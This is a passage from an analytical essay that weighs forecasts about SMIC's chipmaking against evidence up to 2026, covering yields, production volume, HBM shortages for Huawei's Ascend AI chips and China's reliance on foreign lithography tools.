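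Culpan's 2022 column supports Smith on the government's motives. Beijing founded the Big Fund in 2014, five years before Washington restricted Huawei, so the controls did not create the drive for self-sufficiency. But that does not answer the argument about captive customers, because the controls brought SMIC Huawei's most advanced orders, which state money had not done. Culpan's best reply is that a loyal customer can't supply the machines SMIC lacks. Smith added that companies sheltered from global competition lose the feedback that makes them improve.

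This argument is also in some tension with the claim that the controls had failed. If SMIC could still buy almost any foreign tool it needed, it had little immediate reason to try Chinese ones. In 2023 the controls had given SMIC a captive customer but had not yet forced SMIC to buy from Chinese toolmakers.

By 2026 the argument covered the whole supply chain. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* described Morgan Stanley figures reported by the South China Morning Post. The bank examined 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on chokepoints (technologies for which China depends on foreigners), up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 had close links to the chip supply chain.

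The figures show where investors put their money, not whether the companies' products worked. They also don't separate the effects of US controls from those of Chinese policy, so they don't establish the headline's claim that the controls "actually helped". TechRadar went further, suggesting that China might no longer need US hardware. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* is more careful about causes. It says that Chinese buyers of older kinds of chip were switching to domestic suppliers partly as insurance against future controls, but also because of government pressure and because domestic chips had become more competitive.

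Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* (2026), which is critical of the controls, argues that they give China an incentive to build whatever it cannot buy, but accepts that they have delayed China's access to the most advanced processes by several years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the looser rules before 2018 also helped China develop competitive companies. The controls may therefore have delayed SMIC's access to better machines while giving its suppliers a larger home market.

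### Four questions in dispute

1. **How far can DUV go?** CSIS put the limit at 7nm. Lin and Patel thought 5nm achievable, as did Culpan, who doubted that SMIC could go any further. A 5nm-class chip from SMIC would refute CSIS but not Culpan.
2. **At what yield and cost?** Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography is about 30% of the total, so they put the overall increase at around 20%, before any loss of yield. That loss could matter far more. For a phone chip, the gap between yields of 87% and 15% means a nearly sixfold difference in wafer cost per working chip. For an AI chip of six square centimetres, the same defect rates give a yield of 43% in one case and almost zero in the other.
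3. **In what volume?** A few thousand wafers a month can supply a successful phone, but a large AI industry needs many more. Any claim about "scale" therefore has to specify the product.
4. **How much of the supply chain is Chinese?** Huawei's phone contained Chinese-made radio chips, which many people had thought beyond the country's abilities. Its processor nevertheless used some of Arm's designs, and SMIC printed it on Dutch machines. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said that China could not make even 28nm chips without Western equipment and support. Patel compared the supply chain to a jigsaw puzzle: China could replace one missing piece, but not a hundred out of two hundred. SMIC could thus reach 5nm, with a good yield and in large volume, without making China self-sufficient.

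## What the evidence since 2023 shows

### How far DUV has taken SMIC

SMIC stayed on the process it had used for the Mate 60 Pro for about two years. In 2024, Huawei's next flagship phone, the Mate 70 Pro Plus, was rumoured to have a 5nm processor. TechInsights took the phone apart and found the Kirin 9020, made with the same N+2 process as the earlier chip. Savov and Wu (2024) reported in *Huawei’s new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling* that the new chip's die, the piece of silicon, was 15% larger than its predecessor's. A TechInsights analyst told them the chip would still be slower and use more power than a 2019 design that TSMC made with EUV.

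The rumours returned in 2025 with the Kirin X90, a processor for a Huawei laptop. LaPedus reports in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* that TechInsights again found that SMIC had used N+2, and concluded that SMIC had probably not yet reached a 5nm-class process it could run at scale.

SMIC's N+3 process appeared in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) described a teardown that classed N+3 as SMIC's third 7nm-class generation. But N+3's tightest wires were closer together than those of 18A, Intel's newest process, and some commentators took this as a sign that China had caught up with Intel.

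Wire pitch is a poor basis for that comparison. Intel's 18A carries power through wires on the back of the chip, so the wires on the front carry mainly signals and can be further apart. As an illustration, a small circuit that needs room for four signal wires and two power wires would be 192nm tall with all six on the front at a pitch of 32nm. With the power wires on the back and the other four at 36nm, it would be 144nm tall, a quarter smaller despite the wider pitch. Intel also uses a newer kind of transistor and prints its finest layers with EUV, while SMIC needs multi-patterning. TechInsights' newsletter *The Chip Insider* likened the pitch argument to comparing a 4-cylinder engine with a 12-cylinder one by weight.

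Transistor density is a better guide. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That makes N+3 denser than N6, the last of TSMC's 7nm family, but about half as dense as N3P (224 million), the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin AI chips.

The newsletter also noted that SMIC's lag behind TSMC, which TechInsights had put at four years in 2023, had grown to six. By this measure, SMIC was at TSMC's 2019 level in 2023 and at its 2019 or 2020 level in 2025 or 2026, so it covered at most one year of TSMC's progress in two or three years. Culpan's own estimates of the lag grew because he treated SMIC as still at 7nm, but the six-year figure takes its new process into account.

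Epoch AI expects SMIC to produce nothing denser than 5nm-class chips before the end of the decade. Its next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser than N+3. Huawei hopes to get around the limit by stacking layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but its first AI chip to use it is due in 2030.

Culpan's forecast that China would trail by many years has therefore held, and nothing so far contradicts his forecast of a limit at 5nm. Whether SMIC has reached 5nm is less clear. TechInsights called N+3 "5nm-equivalent" in 2025, when it was still a rumour, but the later teardown put it in the 7nm class. CSIS's forecast of a hard stop at 7nm has therefore not been clearly disproved either.

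### Yield and cost

The available yields are outside estimates, and they differ widely. LaPedus collected the two from 2025:

| Who produced the estimate | Basis | 7nm-class yield | 5nm-class yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, 2023 | Sources in China, teardown images and phone tests | about 87%, for a phone chip | none |
| Krish Sankar of the bank TD Cowen, 2025 | Supply-chain checks | under 40% at launch, later 60–70% | under 20%, on a pilot line |
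| Sam Wang, a consultant, 2025 | A model of one phone chip and two AI chips | 25–46% | 15–36% |

SemiAnalysis itself became more pessimistic. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called SMIC's 7nm yields poor and blamed an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making large chips.

The Mate 60 Pro's processor covers about 1.07 square centimetres, so under the simple yield model, a 40% yield means about 0.86 defects per square centimetre, six times the rate SemiAnalysis reported in 2023. Sankar's later figures of 60% and 70% mean 0.48 and 0.33 defects per square centimetre, respectively.

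The next table is an illustration, not SMIC data. It applies two defect rates, 0.3 and 0.48, to chips of different sizes, including the dies in two of Huawei's Ascend AI processors:

| Chip | Area | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.48 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 1.07 cm² | 73% | 60% |
| Die of the Ascend 950 (2026) | 4 cm² | 30% | 15% |
| Large AI chip | 6 cm² | 17% | 6% |
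| Die of the Ascend 910C (2025) | 6.65 cm² | 14% | 4% |

Huawei seems to have designed around this problem. The Ascend 910C and 950 each contain two logic dies, but the 950's are much smaller. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while the 950 depends far more on SMIC. At 0.3 defects, the smaller die roughly doubles the share of silicon that works.

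The model probably underestimates how many large chips work. It assumes that defects are spread randomly, but on real wafers they tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies without defects. It also ignores faulty chips that designers can salvage. If Wang's 46% refers to the phone chip, the simple model predicts that fewer than 1% of the largest Ascend dies would work, while his own lowest figure is 25%.

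There is less evidence on cost, because SMIC's accounts combine its 7nm-class chips with a much larger business in older ones. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 22.0% to 29.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%*, 2026). James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, linked the company's strength to sanctions that had given it a captive AI market. CSIS had expected 7nm production to prove unsustainable, but three years later SMIC is still expanding it. This may simply be because customers with no other supplier are paying for the inefficiency.

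Yield also matters for Culpan's forecast that China might reach 5nm. A pilot line with a 20% yield would fail his soufflé test. By 2026, N+3 was in mass production, so either its yield had improved or Huawei was accepting heavy losses.

### Volume

Gina Raimondo's doubts about scale no longer apply to phones. Sankar estimated in 2025 that SMIC could process about 20,000 wafers a month at 7nm and that Huawei had secured 15,000 of them. At 600 chips a wafer and a 65% yield, Huawei's share would supply about 70 million phone processors a year if used for nothing else. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below higher, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

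AI chips are the harder test. Two groups have estimated how many Huawei produces:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | no total given |
| Huawei Ascend, Epoch AI | no figure | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia, Epoch AI | no figure | 4.5 million | 5.9 million |

Huawei's shipment totals for 2024 and 2025 cannot be used to work out how many dies SMIC made, because Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. The 910C needs two dies and the older 910B needs one, so Huawei's shipments over the two years required only about two million dies, or slightly more. The TSMC stock could have covered all of them, though in practice Huawei used dies from both foundries.

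Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026. They thought SMIC would be able to make enough replacements by then, and that the shortage would be in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The US government announced limits on HBM sales on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. China's total foreign supply of 13 million stacks was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, but the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026.

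Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is higher mainly because half of those chips are 950PRs, a version for which Huawei substituted slower, more plentiful memory. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, close to what Patel and colleagues had expected.

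Unit counts also overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because each Huawei chip has much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power in total.

Huawei also has to share SMIC's production lines. Liang and Li (2026) argued in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's 7nm capacity is a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design. This doesn't necessarily contradict Patel and colleagues, who were writing about supply for Huawei, not for 15 companies. Pan and Baptista (2026) reported in *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* that some of SMIC's equipment orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive.

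SMIC's financial results confirm strong demand but are a weak guide to its advanced production. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, and 凤凰网 reported that the factories ran at 97.3% of capacity. Capacity was about 1.12 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. A 12-inch wafer, the size used for advanced chips, counts as 2.25 of these, so even 60,000 advanced wafers a month would be about 12% of the total. The AI-related growth that SMIC's co-chief executive described was in supporting parts. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, listed power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers.

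The shortage is also visible in data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public records to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. They estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Combined with the 7% estimate, the current figure implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. The estimate rests on assumptions about cooling equipment and chip types, and one site does not represent the whole country. Notably, the site appears to run on 910B and 910C chips, the models for which Huawei had stockpiled TSMC's dies.

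These figures support Culpan's forecast that the true impact of the sanctions was "yet to come". But he was thinking of chipmaking machines, and memory was the tightest limit on Huawei in 2025 and 2026.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The US tightened its export rules on chipmaking equipment in 2023 and again in 2024. McGuire (2025) described the changes in testimony to Congress titled *Protecting the Foundation*. McGuire had worked on export controls at the White House and wanted stricter ones. In December 2024 the US extended its rules to foreign-made tools that contain American technology, but it exempted 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

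The exemption mattered because the Dutch rules still allowed ASML to sell older immersion DUV machines. China bought 90 immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. ASML's engineers could also keep servicing machines in China, and McGuire thought the country probably could not keep its DUV machines running without that servicing. Culpan was right that Washington could widen the ban. Washington widened it on equipment and memory, while its allies left much of the gap in lithography controls open.

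Beijing responded by launching a third phase of the Big Fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Lim (2024) reported in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* that this was about as much as the first two phases together. Lim puts the first phase at 138.7 billion yuan, well above Randall's 98.7 billion. The finance ministry is again the largest shareholder. The fund directly targeted one bottleneck by putting $2 billion into CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. Lim also reported that prosecutors had indicted the head of the fund's management company for bribery in March 2024, which supports reading the 2022 inquiries as corruption cases rather than as a verdict on technology.

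Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023, and McGuire estimated that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably manage no better than 90nm, a process generation from 2004. Lithography has since advanced. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company had delivered its first five immersion DUV machines. They are for 28nm production, though multi-patterning could let such machines make more advanced chips if their alignment is accurate enough. Output is still small. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compared a Chinese output of five machines a year with ASML's 130.

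The Chinese machines are not wholly Chinese either. SMIC is testing an advanced DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, another Shanghai company, in an effort that Huawei coordinates. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

EUV is much further off. In *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, Potkin reported for Reuters in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, partly with components from old ASML equipment and restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip, and its builders were struggling to match Zeiss's optics.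 The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips.

In October 2026 Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source and claimed that 90% of its parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put the source three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use sources of about 250 watts or more, so each exposure with the Chinese source would take roughly 17 times as long. A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine. Experts interviewed for *China talks up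 EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within a decade. They suggested that such announcements served partly to attract funding and to press Washington to relax its controls.

On self-sufficiency, then, Culpan's 2022 verdict still describes the most advanced chips, which depend on Dutch machines and, for many Ascends, on foreign memory.
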